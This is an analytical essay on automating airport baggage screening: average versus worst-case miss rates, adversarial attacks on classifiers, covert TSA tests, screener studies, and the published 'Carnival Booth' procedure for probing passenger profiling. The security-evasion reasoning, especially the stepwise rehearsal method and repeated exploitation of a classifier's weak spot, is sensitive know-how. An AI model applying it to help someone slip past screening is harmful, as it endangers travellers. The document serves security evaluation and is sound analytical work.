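# Why baggage screening and similar tasks resist full automation even when machines make fewer errors

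## The argument, its terms and a worked example

Baggage screening is the search of passengers' luggage for weapons, explosives and other objects that aviation rules keep off aircraft. People do much of this work by looking at X-ray images, but machines have long cleared many checked bags unaided, and since 2023 European Union law has let approved software replace routine human viewing of some cabin-bag images. One objection to further automation holds even where the machine makes fewer errors than the people it would replace. An attacker, meaning a person who tries to get a banned object past the screening, chooses what to bring and how to pack it. A machine can miss fewer items than people do across all bags and still be easier for an attacker to get past, because the attacker needs only one kind of bag that it misses dependably.

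Spam filters, network intrusion detectors and biometric locks have the same problem. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) attributes it to classical design methods, which don't account for people who deliberately manipulate the data. The paper recommends measuring performance under attack separately, before deploying a system.

### A bag's path and its two error rates

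At a checkpoint, the bag goes through an X-ray machine or a CT scanner, which builds a three-dimensional image, and a security officer (the screener) studies the result. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) describe how the screener decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless or might contain a prohibited item and needs a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* lists guns, knives, improvised bombs, self-defence sprays and electric shock devices among the items screeners look for.

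Two kinds of automation can precede or replace the screener's decision. An explosives detection system (EDS) is an X-ray or CT machine that automatically raises an alarm on material resembling explosive. Prohibited-items software, which EU law calls APID software, recognises weapons and other banned objects in the image, largely by shape. If either raises an alarm, a person or a machine has to resolve it. If neither does, and no screener looks at the image, the bag goes back to its owner.

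The screening can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of bags containing a prohibited item that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it flags. Researchers often report the hit rate instead, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The two errors trade off against each other. As Sterchi and colleagues point out, a screener who becomes more willing to call a bag suspicious will catch more prohibited items but also stop more harmless bags, and one who flagged every bag would miss nothing but have a false alarm rate of 100%. We therefore can't tell whether a low miss rate reflects good screening without also knowing the false alarm rate.

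Miss rates also depend on what the testers put in the bags. Suppose a test set contains several kinds of item and packing, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and that the screening misses them at rates m₁, m₂ and so on. Then:

- average miss rate = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …
- worst-case miss rate = the largest of m₁, m₂, …

The shares come from whoever assembled the test, and the second line omits them. This matters for published figures on commercial software. For its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), the Swiss research centre CASRA surveyed ten providers of software that detects prohibited items. Those willing to give numbers mostly reported detection rates above 80%, often above 90%, with false alarm rates averaging below 5%. But the providers had no common set of prohibited items to test on, so each rate is an average over its own mix of objects, and CASRA warns that the rates are not comparable.

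### Why the average stops predicting

Predicting later performance from a test result relies on two common assumptions in machine learning, together called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Later cases must come from the same distribution as the test cases, and each case must be independent of the others. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, observes that an attacker can break both assumptions. The attacker can draw inputs from a different distribution, with more of the cases the system handles badly, and can make each attempt depend on the last by trying different inputs until one works and then repeating it.

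The second move needs very little skill. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered examples and hopes for an error. Goodfellow works out what happens when the attacker then repeats the error. With an error rate r, the first mistake comes after 1/r attempts on average, or 50 attempts for an image classifier that errs on 2% of ordinary pictures. An attacker with 10,000 attempts repeats that picture for the remaining 9,950, which brings the error rate over the whole run to 99.51%. To hold that rate to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000, and a longer run would still push the rate above 5%.

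A real checkpoint does not face 10,000 bombs, so the example's structure applies to baggage screening but its numbers do not. The 2% figure was accurate for pictures that arrive by chance, but it was almost no guide to performance on a series of pictures that somebody had chosen.

For luggage, the miss rate for the worst kind of packing depends on how finely the kinds are divided. Software that always gives the same answer to the same image misses any single image either 0% or 100% of the time, so if every image counts as its own kind, a single miss makes the worst-case rate 100%. But a physical bag never produces exactly the same image twice, because it lies differently on the belt and its contents shift. The useful unit is a kind of packing that a person could reproduce, and its miss rate can fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

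### An invented example

The figures below are made up. They assume that the machine and the human raise false alarms equally often, that attackers can pack in only two ways, and that the "special" packing makes up 1% of the test set.

| Invented miss rates | Ordinary packing | Special packing | Average on the test set | Informed attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2% | 90% | 2.9% | 90% |
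| Human | 30% | 20% | 29.9% | 30% |

The machine's average miss rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 2.9%. The human's is 0.99 × 30% + 0.01 × 20%, or 29.9%. On this test the machine looks ten times better. An attacker who knows the table uses the special packing against the machine and gets through nine times in ten. Against the human he packs the ordinary way, because the human misses more of those bags, and gets through three times in ten, a third as often as against the machine.

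The test set gives accurate averages for its mix of bags, and a larger one with the same proportions would give the same averages. The two averages would be equal only if special packings made up about 29% of the set. A careful tester might still notice that special packings, which are 1% of the set, produce nearly a third of the machine's misses, but only if somebody had thought to include them. A kind of packing that is missing from the test affects neither the average nor the worst case the test can show.

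The right column to judge by depends on who the attackers are. Security technologist Bruce Schneier made an early case for the machine in *Let Computers Screen Air Baggage* (2006). He argues that passenger screening exists to catch amateurs, copycats and the unstable, and that nobody should expect it to stop clever, well-funded groups. Amateurs do not know the figures in the table, and if they pack items in the same proportions as the test set, the average is the right measure and the machine performs much better.

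Suppose a share q of attackers are informed and the rest pack as in the test set. With the invented figures, the machine and the human let through equal shares of attackers when q is about 31%, and the machine does better below that. If a success by an informed attacker does ten times the harm of a success by an amateur, the break-even share falls to about 4%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for image classifiers, in which one hardened model is worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers of the specified kind turn up at least 7.1% of the time. Schneier's conclusion therefore holds if informed attackers are rare and not much more dangerous than the others, but the second condition is hard to believe. He also wants screening to leave professionals uncertain enough to choose other targets, and a way of packing that works nine times in ten leaves them with little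 uncertainty.

The table does not show how an attacker would fare if the machine and the human both checked the same bag, or if one of them were chosen at random to check it.

### What has to be true

The argument holds only if the machine has a weak spot, an attacker can find it, the attacker can exploit it repeatedly, and people do not share it. The last three conditions are close to a list Goodfellow contributed to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, where he says security depends on whether errors are easy to find, highly repeatable and shared between models. If any of the four conditions is not met, the machine's lower average miss rate is a fair reason to prefer it.

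A weak spot here means a recognisable kind of bag on which the miss rate is far above the average. Misses by X-ray software are not random. *DERA* (2026) cites statistical analyses of the standard image collections in which small objects account for a disproportionate share of missed detections, and *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) lists heavy clutter, overlapping objects and differences between scanners as unsolved problems. Providers repeatedly told CASRA that strong overlap and certain orientations reduce detection, though less so with several viewing angles and least with CT. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, guns and knives usually have well-defined shapes that software can recognise by geometry, while improvised explosive devices vary widely and are often hidden inside things that look harmless. These findings show that performance is uneven,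 but not that any deployed system misses a particular way of packing 90% of the time. Much of the dispute is about whether some bags are reliably missed or only harder to screen.

Finding the weak spot may be the hardest part. Goodfellow considers an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded door. If the only way to test the glasses is to walk up to the door, each failure risks arrest, so a low error rate deters experimentation. The same holds for the invented machine. An attacker who tried randomly chosen packings at a live checkpoint would be caught about 97 times in 100, against 70 in 100 with the human. The low average error rate protects the checkpoint only until the attacker can experiment elsewhere. Goodfellow notes that an attacker could buy a copy of a commercial system and test it in private. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*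 adds that an attacker could steal the model, build an imitation from similar data, or use trial and error where failure has no consequences.

The defender may not know the weak spot either. Kak (2019), in *The Truth Behind Machine Learning and AI*, a talk to a workshop on security applications, warned that nobody yet fully understood how deep-learning tools fail. For airport baggage, he worried that a clever adversary who understood the method's limits could build a one-off threat around them. Such an adversary would not need many trials, but would have to be right about the limits.

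A miss is more useful to an attacker if it can be repeated. People miss things partly because they are tired or distracted, so the same screener might judge the same bag differently an hour later. CASRA lists as an advantage of the software that it neither tires nor loses concentration. This consistency helps against amateurs, but it also means that what worked in a private test will probably work later at the airport. Adding randomness to the software's answers helps less than one might hope. Goodfellow shows that if a model is wrong more often than right on even a single input, a patient attacker can settle on that input and succeed more than half the time.

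Human screeners have weak spots too. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage, disguise and odd lighting deceive human guards, and overlapping objects and awkward orientations cause problems for screeners much as they do for software. Statistics on human screening hint at this. The strength of evidence that screeners perceive seems to vary 1.7 to 2 times as much across bags with a prohibited item as across harmless ones, and Sterchi and colleagues suggest one possible explanation is that prohibited items differ in difficulty. An average over human screeners therefore hides hard cases as well. Suppose that in the invented example the human also missed 90% of special packings. The human average would rise only to 30.6%, but the informed attacker would now succeed 90% of the time against either, and the human would no longer have an advantage. The argument works only if people fail on different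 cases from the machine, which is a stronger requirement than being good at the job.

### The same weak spot at every lane

An airport that installs the same program at twenty lanes in effect has the same inspector at every lane. Most providers told CASRA that their software needs no special calibration after installation, and CASRA infers from this that the software tolerates variation between machines of the same model. This consistency helps the airport, but it also means that a way of packing a bag that gets past one lane should get past the others. Human screeners differ in skill and in how readily they call a bag suspicious, and a passenger can seldom choose who will inspect the bag. However, screeners who train on the same image library may well share some gaps.

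The effect is greatest for plots that need several bags. If four people must each get a bag through, and each bag's outcome is independent of the others, then at the invented rates all four succeed about 66% of the time against the machine (0.9⁴) and 0.8% of the time against the human screeners (0.3⁴). The four-bag plot is therefore about 80 times as likely to succeed against the machine as against the screeners, compared with three times for a single bag.

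Buying scanners from several suppliers should help, but it is uncertain how much, because different brands may share the same weaknesses. Biggio, quoted in an article in Communications of the ACM, observes that different classifiers often learn the same correlations from the data, so an input that fools one may fool another. According to the article, systems trained on the same image collection can also inherit the same faults.

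Uniformity also helps the defender. Once the operator knows about a weak spot, one update can close it at every lane, whereas thousands of screeners would have to unlearn a habit one by one. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who moves second has a large advantage, because he can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them. RAND, drawing on the wartime contest between radar and the devices built to defeat it, emphasizes speed in noticing that the enemy has beaten a capability, withdrawing it and fielding its replacement.

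The difficult step at a checkpoint is noticing that the software has missed a threat. A missed threat raises no alarm, so if nobody looks at images without alarms, nothing prompts an inquiry. Updating the software also takes time. Most providers in the CASRA survey said they need hundreds if not thousands of images to teach their software a new type of item. Collecting real images is slow and expensive, although some providers can merge images of threats into images of harmless bags. Goodfellow doubts that occasional updates are enough. He calls any model that stays fixed between updates a "sitting duck" once somebody finds a weak point, and he would prefer models that keep changing while in use. He offers this as a direction for research and supports it with only a toy demonstration.

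### Three things called full automation

People who argue about full automation in screening often mean different things by it, and the argument from weak spots applies more to some of those meanings than to others.

The most modest meaning is that the machine clears every bag on which it raises no alarm. The trade calls this alarm-only viewing, where people see only the images that the machine has flagged. World Border Security Congress' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening* carries a manufacturer's announcement of European approval for software that lets operators skip routine image review in this way. Alarm-only viewing differs from "operator assist", the term Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence* uses for software that marks suspicious objects while a person still views every image.

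In a more ambitious sense, automation means that the machine also resolves alarms, deciding whether a flagged bag is dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), where an airport uses EDS equipment, either a screener views each image or APID software analyses it, but every alarm from the software must be resolved to a screener's satisfaction. Airports Council International's *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* (2026) also describes people as central to adjudicating alarms, with AI in a supporting role.

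That division of labour limits false alarms and reassures passengers and regulators that a person remains involved. It doesn't protect against the attack described here, because a bag packed around the machine's weak spot raises no alarm and so never reaches the person. The argument therefore applies in full to alarm-only viewing, the most modest of the three. If a machine resolved alarms as well, an attacker could also succeed with a bag that the first check flags but the second wrongly clears.

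Removing people altogether would also require a machine to do the secondary search, open the bag and deal with its owner. Even Schneier, writing in favour of computers, wanted them to do only the quick sort and leave the exceptions to the screeners.

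## Human screeners: how often they miss and how predictable they are

The human in the invented example missed 30% of ordinary bags. Public figures for real US checkpoints come mostly from covert tests, in which an official tester poses as a passenger and tries to carry a prohibited item through. The government keeps most results secret, and the best-known figure doesn't measure how well people screen X-ray images of bags.

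### Covert tests from 2001 to 2015

In tests between November 2001 and February 2002, screeners missed 70% of knives, 30% of guns and 60% of fake bombs. Schneier, who cites these figures in his 2006 essay, doesn't say how many attempts there were or how the testers packed the items. He also cites a later series in which testers got bomb-making parts through in all 21 attempts. That result surprised him less, because explosives don't set off metal detectors and disassembled electronics can look harmless. Passing a battery and some wire is also a different kind of failure from overlooking a visible knife, because the screener may have judged the image correctly.

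The most quoted result is a leaked figure. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 96%. Their sources were unnamed officials who knew the results of an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The figure is well supported, since officials also confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. But the inspector general's office (OIG) never published it. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), withholds the number of tests, the airport names and all the results.

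It is less clear what the 70 attempts tested. According to the summary, the objective was to measure how well body scanners, their software and the screeners identify and resolve possible threats. The summary doesn't mention X-ray images of bags. The inspector general, John Roth, described the test similarly a year later (Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*), and Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* refers to failures in the use of body imagers. In the one attempt that ABC News described in detail, the tester set off a metal detector, and a screener patted him down without finding the fake bomb on his back. But Roth (2015), in *TSA: Security Gaps*, told a House committee that the auditors had tested the checkpoint as a whole rather than its separate parts. Some of the attempts may have involved bags, but nobody without access to the secret report can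 say how many.

The 67 failures in 70 tests also partly reflect the performance of machines, which often screened first. This weakens the result as a reason to replace people with machines. Since 2013, software on the body scanners has marked suspicious areas with a box on a generic outline of a body, and the officer no longer sees an image of the passenger. If the software misses an object, the officer has no box to check. This arrangement resembles alarm-only viewing of bags. Roth attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error.

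The 2015 testers may not have been especially skilled. ABC News called them "Red Teams" and put the tests at dozens of airports, but Roth testified that auditors without special knowledge or training had run them at eight. John Pistole, then head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs or oversees US checkpoints, had told Congress in 2013 that the testers of the time were "super terrorists" who knew the protocols exactly, but that defence doesn't fit Roth's auditors. If they succeeded nearly every time, the checkpoints were weak even against the amateurs whom Schneier wants screening to catch. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because 67 successes in 70 would put the true success rate between about 88% and 99% if the attempts were independent and equally difficult. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that Roth also said the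 TSA's own tests had given similar results.

### Tests of checked bags, and tests since 2015

Covert tests of checked baggage have produced no public miss rate. Roth told the House committee that a 2014 round had found significant human and technical weaknesses, and that the TSA had not improved on its 2009 performance despite spending over $550 million. The TSA also had no process for finding out why equipment failed a test and couldn't independently check whether the explosives detection systems in use still met their detection standards, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on machines. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again lists weaknesses in screeners, procedures and equipment but withholds the details.

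Auditors tested the checkpoints again in 2017. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), attributes weaknesses to the same combination of screeners, equipment and procedures, but includes no test results. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) cite a single source who said that more than half the tests had ended in failure. When ABC News suggested 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source also called the result an improvement on 2015. The 80% figure is weak evidence for anything more exact than "most", because ABC News proposed it and only one person accepted it as roughly right.

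The TSA runs its own covert tests, and in 2015 it found deficiencies in how it ran them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed these tests in 2019 but left the results out of the public version of its report.

Even less is public about the most recent audit, for which no failure rate has come out. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the inspector general issued a classified report on 1 November 2025, after testers had tried to take simulated weapons or explosives through checkpoints. DHS had restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The finding apparently concerned shoes, which passengers had been allowed to keep on since July 2025. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) says the auditors found that TSA scanners could not screen shoes effectively.

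DHS and the TSA call the audit misleading and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. We can't tell from the number of tests how many the checkpoints passed. In September 2026 the head of the TSA said the agency was doing "a much better job" of detecting threats, but CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* quotes no figures from him to support this.

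If the reports about shoes are right, the audit found a weakness in how the equipment screens shoes, and anyone who follows the news now knows about it. An attacker would still need to know which shoes and materials get through, and how often.

### Why these figures can't be compared with a vendor's

Comparing the 2015 figure with the detection rates above 80% that software providers reported to CASRA is flawed in several ways. It makes software seem to catch nearly twenty times as much as people do.

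A covert tester chooses an item and a way of hiding it that he hopes will get it through, while a vendor runs its software on a collection of images. The vendor's figure is an average, but the success rate of a tester who knows the system well approaches the worst-case miss rate. The vendor of the invented machine could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 97%, while covert testers who knew about the special packing would report a detection rate of 10%.

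Covert tests and vendors' tests also measure different things. A covert test at a checkpoint can fail because of the body scanner, the pat-down, the procedure or the person at the X-ray screen, while a vendor's test covers only the reading of X-ray images. The published covert results also lack a false alarm rate, which vendors usually report. Laboratory results may not hold at an airport, and Uniting Aviation's article on AI screening, whose author co-founded a company that makes such software, advises buyers to ask for detection rates in the field as well as in the lab.

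In a fair comparison, the same testers would take the same items past both systems, with equal time to study each system, and the false alarms would be counted. None of the public results comes from such a test.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Laboratory experiments can study the person separately from the rest of the checkpoint. Their best-known finding is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in artificial images that imitated X-rays of luggage, with semi-transparent objects that could overlap. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who rarely found one gave up on an image sooner and became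 more willing to call it empty.

Newly trained airport screeners, like laboratory volunteers with little at stake, detect a larger share of threats when threats are common. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 new TSA officers search five blocks of simulated bags as part of their final evaluation after training. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the officers learned after each answer whether they were right. Threats were rare again in the fifth block, but the officers detected more of them than in the first three, so a burst of frequent threats with feedback seems to help for a while. Because the officers were all new, the experiment is weaker evidence about experienced screeners.

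Part of the effect is a change in screeners' willingness to call a bag suspicious, which also moves the false alarm rate, as Sterchi and colleagues noted. The rise from 7% to 30% should therefore not be read as a loss of eyesight or skill. Rarity also differs by item. Bombs almost never appear at a checkpoint, but in one country, according to Uniting Aviation's article, one bag in ten held a lighter. Screeners there get plenty of practice at finding lighters but almost none at finding bombs.

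The effect raises an attacker's chances of getting a rare item through at every lane, but he still can't predict which bag will get through. Even the 30% miss rate in the experiment is far from the reliable success he would want.

### Threat image projection

Airports can make targets less rare with threat image projection, software in the X-ray machine that occasionally shows screeners an artificial threat during normal work. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes two versions. For cabin bags, the software places the image of a weapon or bomb at a random position in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. For hold bags, where the screener usually can't see the passenger or the luggage, it can show an entirely fictional bag. The system records a hit if the screener reports the threat in time, and otherwise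 displays a message that he has missed a projected image.

The machine records every answer, so an employer can in principle learn how good each screener is. To check whether the scores were stable enough for that, Hofer and Schwaninger compared each person's hit rate on even days with their hit rate on odd days. The correlation would be 1 if the screeners' relative results on one set of days perfectly predicted those on the other, and 0 if they did not predict them at all.

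For 333 cabin-bag screeners, with a projected threat in about one bag in 50, the correlation was 0.19 for one month's data and 0.33 for seven months'. Nearly everyone had a very high hit rate, so the test couldn't rank them. They apparently scored so high because they had already spent several weeks with the same standard library of images. For 74 hold-bag screeners, Hofer and Schwaninger used a harder library. It contained 64 improvised bombs chosen by police experts, each shown in eight bags of differing difficulty, and a harmless version of every bag. For this group, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

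With a difficult enough library and several months of data, projection can identify the weaker screeners. It is worse at measuring their false alarms. On cabin bags, the system counts every alarm without a projected threat the same way, even if the screener has found a real knife. The hold version solves this by including harmless fictional bags, on which any alarm is false.

Projection can't measure how well a screener would do against someone trying to avoid detection. The software picks images at random from a fixed library, so the result is another average over a test set. The cabin-bag screeners' near-perfect scores illustrate the danger of relying on that average, since the screeners had practised on the items for weeks and an attacker has no reason to bring one of them.

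### What an attacker could predict

The supposed advantage of human screeners over software, that their misses are hard to predict, depends on what causes those misses. The four-bag plot can serve as an example again, this time with screeners who miss 30% of the weapons in a test.

- If the misses depend on the moment, so that anybody might overlook any weapon three times in ten, the plot succeeds 0.8% of the time, as before, and studying the screeners gains the attacker nothing.
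- If three screeners in ten miss everything and the others nothing, his chance is still 0.8% when four randomly assigned people check the bags, but it rises to 30% when one person checks all four.
- If everybody misses the same three ways of packing in ten, an attacker who knows one of them gets all four bags through every time.

The average is 30% in each case, so a covert test or projection score that reports only an average can't distinguish between them. There is some research evidence on each.

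Screeners differ in how often they raise alarms and how often they catch threats. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, the most cautious screener raised an alarm on 19% of bags without a projected threat, and the least cautious on 0%. The high correlations among the hold-bag screeners show that differences in hit rate can persist for months. A manager with the data could predict who will miss more threats. An insider might also have the data, but a passenger in the queue doesn't.

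Screeners also change over time. The hold-bag study split sixteen months of data in two ways. The correlation was 0.94 between even and odd days, but 0.75 between the first eight months and the last eight. Each half contains about the same amount of data, so the lower figure suggests that some screeners had improved or declined relative to their colleagues. The cabin study showed the opposite pattern, but its scores were too close to the ceiling to tell us much. Performance also begins to suffer after only ten minutes at the screen, according to Uniting Aviation's article, which cites 2015 work by Meuter and Lacherez. This fatigue is broadly predictable, but an attacker could exploit it only if he could tell how long the screener had been sitting there.

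The argument depends most on whether one screener would give different answers to the same bag, and the projection data can't show that. The software chose images at random, so Hofer and Schwaninger could not give everyone the same series, and their correlations compare overall hit rates instead of repeated answers to one image.

There is stronger evidence for weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement*, tested 134 screeners with at least two years' experience and 134 novices. Participants looked for eight guns and eight knives they had just seen. Each weapon appeared from an easy and a difficult angle, in simple and cluttered bags, and with little or much overlap from other objects. Including a harmless version of every bag, there were 256 images, each shown for four seconds.

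Difficult angles, clutter and overlap all made the screeners perform markedly worse, and experience reduced these effects only slightly. If the size of each effect followed a bell curve across screeners, we can estimate from the published statistics that about 99% of them did worse with cluttered bags, 94% with difficult angles and 89% with heavy overlap. Experience helped far more in a second test, which showed many less familiar prohibited items in clear view for ten seconds. Training can evidently teach people what a gas spray looks like in an X-ray image, but it helps them much less to recognise a gun seen end-on under a pile of other things.

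An attacker can guess which bags are hard to screen without buying a scanner or watching a checkpoint. The 2001–2002 tests are consistent with this, since screeners missed knives more than twice as often as guns. It is therefore easier to predict which bags screeners will find hard than whether a particular hard bag will get through. Schwaninger and colleagues measured overall accuracy and didn't report any way of packing a bag that every screener missed. Screeners in their study also differed a good deal in how well they coped with the difficult images, so an attacker's chances depend on who is at the screen.

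Overlapping objects and awkward angles also trouble software, so people probably share some of its weaknesses. A human advantage is more plausible for failures specific to software, such as those caused by a gap in its training images. The equipment also matters. The 2005 test used flat black-and-white images, whereas newer CT scanners let the screener rotate the image of the bag and look beneath a laptop, which should help particularly with angles and overlap.

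### Schneier's case for the computer

Schneier argued in 2006 that people are good at spotting something they know to look for, such as a lion in tall grass, but that after a long series of nearly identical images the brain stops expecting an exception and fails to notice it. He said casinos rotate their dealers for the same reason. He thought computers should eventually do most of this work because they excel at boring, repetitive tasks. He accepted that they would raise many false alarms and let some dangerous things through, but he considered this better than relying on bored people. Schneier (2011), in *Human Pattern-Matching Failures in Airport Screening*, repeated the point about rare anomalies.

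The rare-target experiments broadly support his view of attention, though the TSA officers' recovery after a burst of practice suggests that employers can do something about lapses. Because attackers who find aircraft too difficult can switch to shopping malls, he would settle for a cursory check of bags and spend more on intelligence, investigation and trained staff walking around the airport. On that view, other defences have to deal with the occasional clever attacker who beats the machine.

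Schneier considers attackers who adapt, but only to human screeners. His smuggler positions a weapon carefully in the bag, adds metal objects to distract the screener, or takes a bomb apart. Replacing the screener with a computer would remove the boredom that helps these tricks succeed, but smugglers could still use them. Positioning would still matter, and extra metal would add clutter even though it wouldn't distract anyone. Software that recognizes bombs by shape could miss a dismantled one, although an explosives detection system might still detect the material. Schneier doesn't say how well the smuggler would do after studying the computer as closely as he had studied the screener.

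He also doesn't say where the uncertainty that is supposed to deter professional attackers would come from once a computer does the sorting. Human screeners provide some of it by accident, because one raises an alarm on almost nothing and another on nearly a fifth of bags. An airport may not want that variation, but a professional planning an attack can't easily tell which screener he will meet.

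## How attackers can find a weak spot first: passenger profiling and a second-hand body scanner

Software that selects passengers for searches is more consistent than a roster of screeners, so an attacker can study it more easily. From 1999, US airlines used the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS) to choose which travellers would get a more thorough search. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that a terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights to learn which of them the program would choose, and that random selection would be safer for this reason. CAPPS assessed people rather than bags, but the paper shows how much someone can learn about a screening system just by going through it.

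### What a harmless trip reveals

The idea behind CAPPS came from a White House commission, which proposed in 1997 to separate the large majority of passengers who pose little or no risk from a small minority who deserve more attention. The government kept the details secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss pieced them together from news articles, leaks and interviews with airport staff. By their account, the software compared a passenger's history of ticket purchases with a secret profile and produced a score. The passengers with the highest scores on each flight, between 3% and 8% of them, got extra screening, as did a few others chosen at random. At first, the extra screening covered only their checked bags. After 11 September 2001, screeners could also search the passengers and their cabin bags.

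Passengers can hardly fail to notice such a search. The paper mentions Charles Simonyi of Microsoft, who realised after security staff had unpacked his cabin bags on trip after trip that they wanted only him. (He described this in 1997, so he must have met an earlier scheme than the one of 1999.) Chakrabarti and Strauss turn this visibility into a procedure:

1. The group sends a member on a flight with no weapon and no intention of doing harm.
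2. If he gets the extra search, the group sets him aside and sends somebody else.
3. If he doesn't, he flies again, several times, to make sure that the result holds.
4. The group gives the weapon to a member whom the system has repeatedly ignored.

A search would find nothing until the last step, so a failed attempt costs the group little more than the ticket. The group can do this without ever learning what is in the profile.

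The method works because CAPPS judged the person, who is the same on the rehearsal and the attack. A bag changes when somebody puts a weapon in it, so attackers who get a harmless bag through without a search learn very little about what would happen if it held a bomb. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore thought that bag searches, unlike profiles, were hard to probe. Attackers can only really test a bag search by bringing the weapon, and they are arrested if the test fails.

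In their example, an airport can give 8 passengers in 100 the extra search. If it draws all 8 at random, everyone has an 8% chance of being searched, whatever they have learned beforehand. If it instead uses the profile to pick 6 and draws the other 2 at random from the remaining 94, an attacker who knows that the profile won't pick him has a 2 in 94 chance, or about 2.1%. For a plot that needs four people to avoid the extra search, the chance that all four do so rises from about 72% (0.92⁴) to about 92% (0.979⁴), provided the group can find four members whom the profile won't pick.

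Step 3 is necessary because the system ranked each passenger against the others on the same flight, so somebody near the cut-off might get the extra search on one day and not on the next. A person whom the profile picks half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of making four trips in a row without the extra search, but only a 1 in 64 chance of making six.

### How much the group gains

Avoiding the extra search doesn't mean avoiding arrest, since everybody goes through the ordinary screening. In the paper's model the extra search catches 75% of armed attackers and the ordinary screening 25%. Chakrabarti and Strauss chose both values arbitrarily. With purely random selection, the chance of catching an attacker is

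0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 92% = 29%.

Against a member whom the profile is certain to ignore, it is

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 98% = 26%.

The difference is 3 percentage points (the paper gives it as four). The attacker has cut his chance of an extra search to about a quarter, yet he is only slightly less likely to be arrested. In the same model, random selection would catch 42.8% of attackers if the detection rate of ordinary screening rose from 25% to 40%. By the paper's figures, the quality of the search everyone undergoes matters far more than the choice between profiling and random selection.

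The real distribution of scores was secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated several possibilities, running 7,000 attacks for each combination of score distribution and number of trial flights. All the scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 points. In one version terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30, and in a better-tuned one they averaged 70 and 20. The choice of distribution made little difference. If the group waited for four unflagged trips before attacking, CAPPS did worse than random selection, and after six the score was no help.

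That result concerns the member who passes, not how many people the group must try first. The same assumptions give an estimate of that number. With the weaker profile, about seven in ten terrorists would score below the cut-off, so the first or second recruit would usually pass. With the better-tuned profile, only about one in six would score below it. A group would then have to try six people on average, and a cell of four would have only about an even chance of including someone who could pass. A good profile can therefore still stop a small group, even though it fails against a large one.

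The comparison also depends on how many attackers would rehearse. In the model, CAPPS catches more attackers than random selection whenever the profile picks more than 6% of them. If the profile picks half of those who haven't rehearsed and none of those who have, CAPPS catches more attackers overall unless over 88% have rehearsed. This threshold doesn't depend on how good the searches are. If a successful attack by a group that rehearsed does ten times as much harm as one by a group that didn't, the threshold for preventing more harm is about 42%. The paper's claim that any such system is "bound to be less secure" than random selection holds only if most dangerous attackers rehearse.

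### When a profile still helps

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that a trial flight may discourage the attacker. They call the chance that the profile picks him C, and the detection rates of ordinary and extra screening p₁ and p₂. Leaving out random selections, his chance of getting a weapon on board is

(1 − C)(1 − p₁) + C(1 − p₂).

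In their example C is 60%, p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 85%, and a lone attacker won't go ahead unless he has at least a 25% chance of success. Without a trial flight his chance is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 15%, or 41%, so he attacks. If he makes the trial flight, he has a 60% chance of learning that he is on the list. He then expects to succeed only 15% of the time and gives up. He has a 40% chance of learning that he isn't, in which case he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. Overall, he succeeds in 32% of cases instead of 41%.

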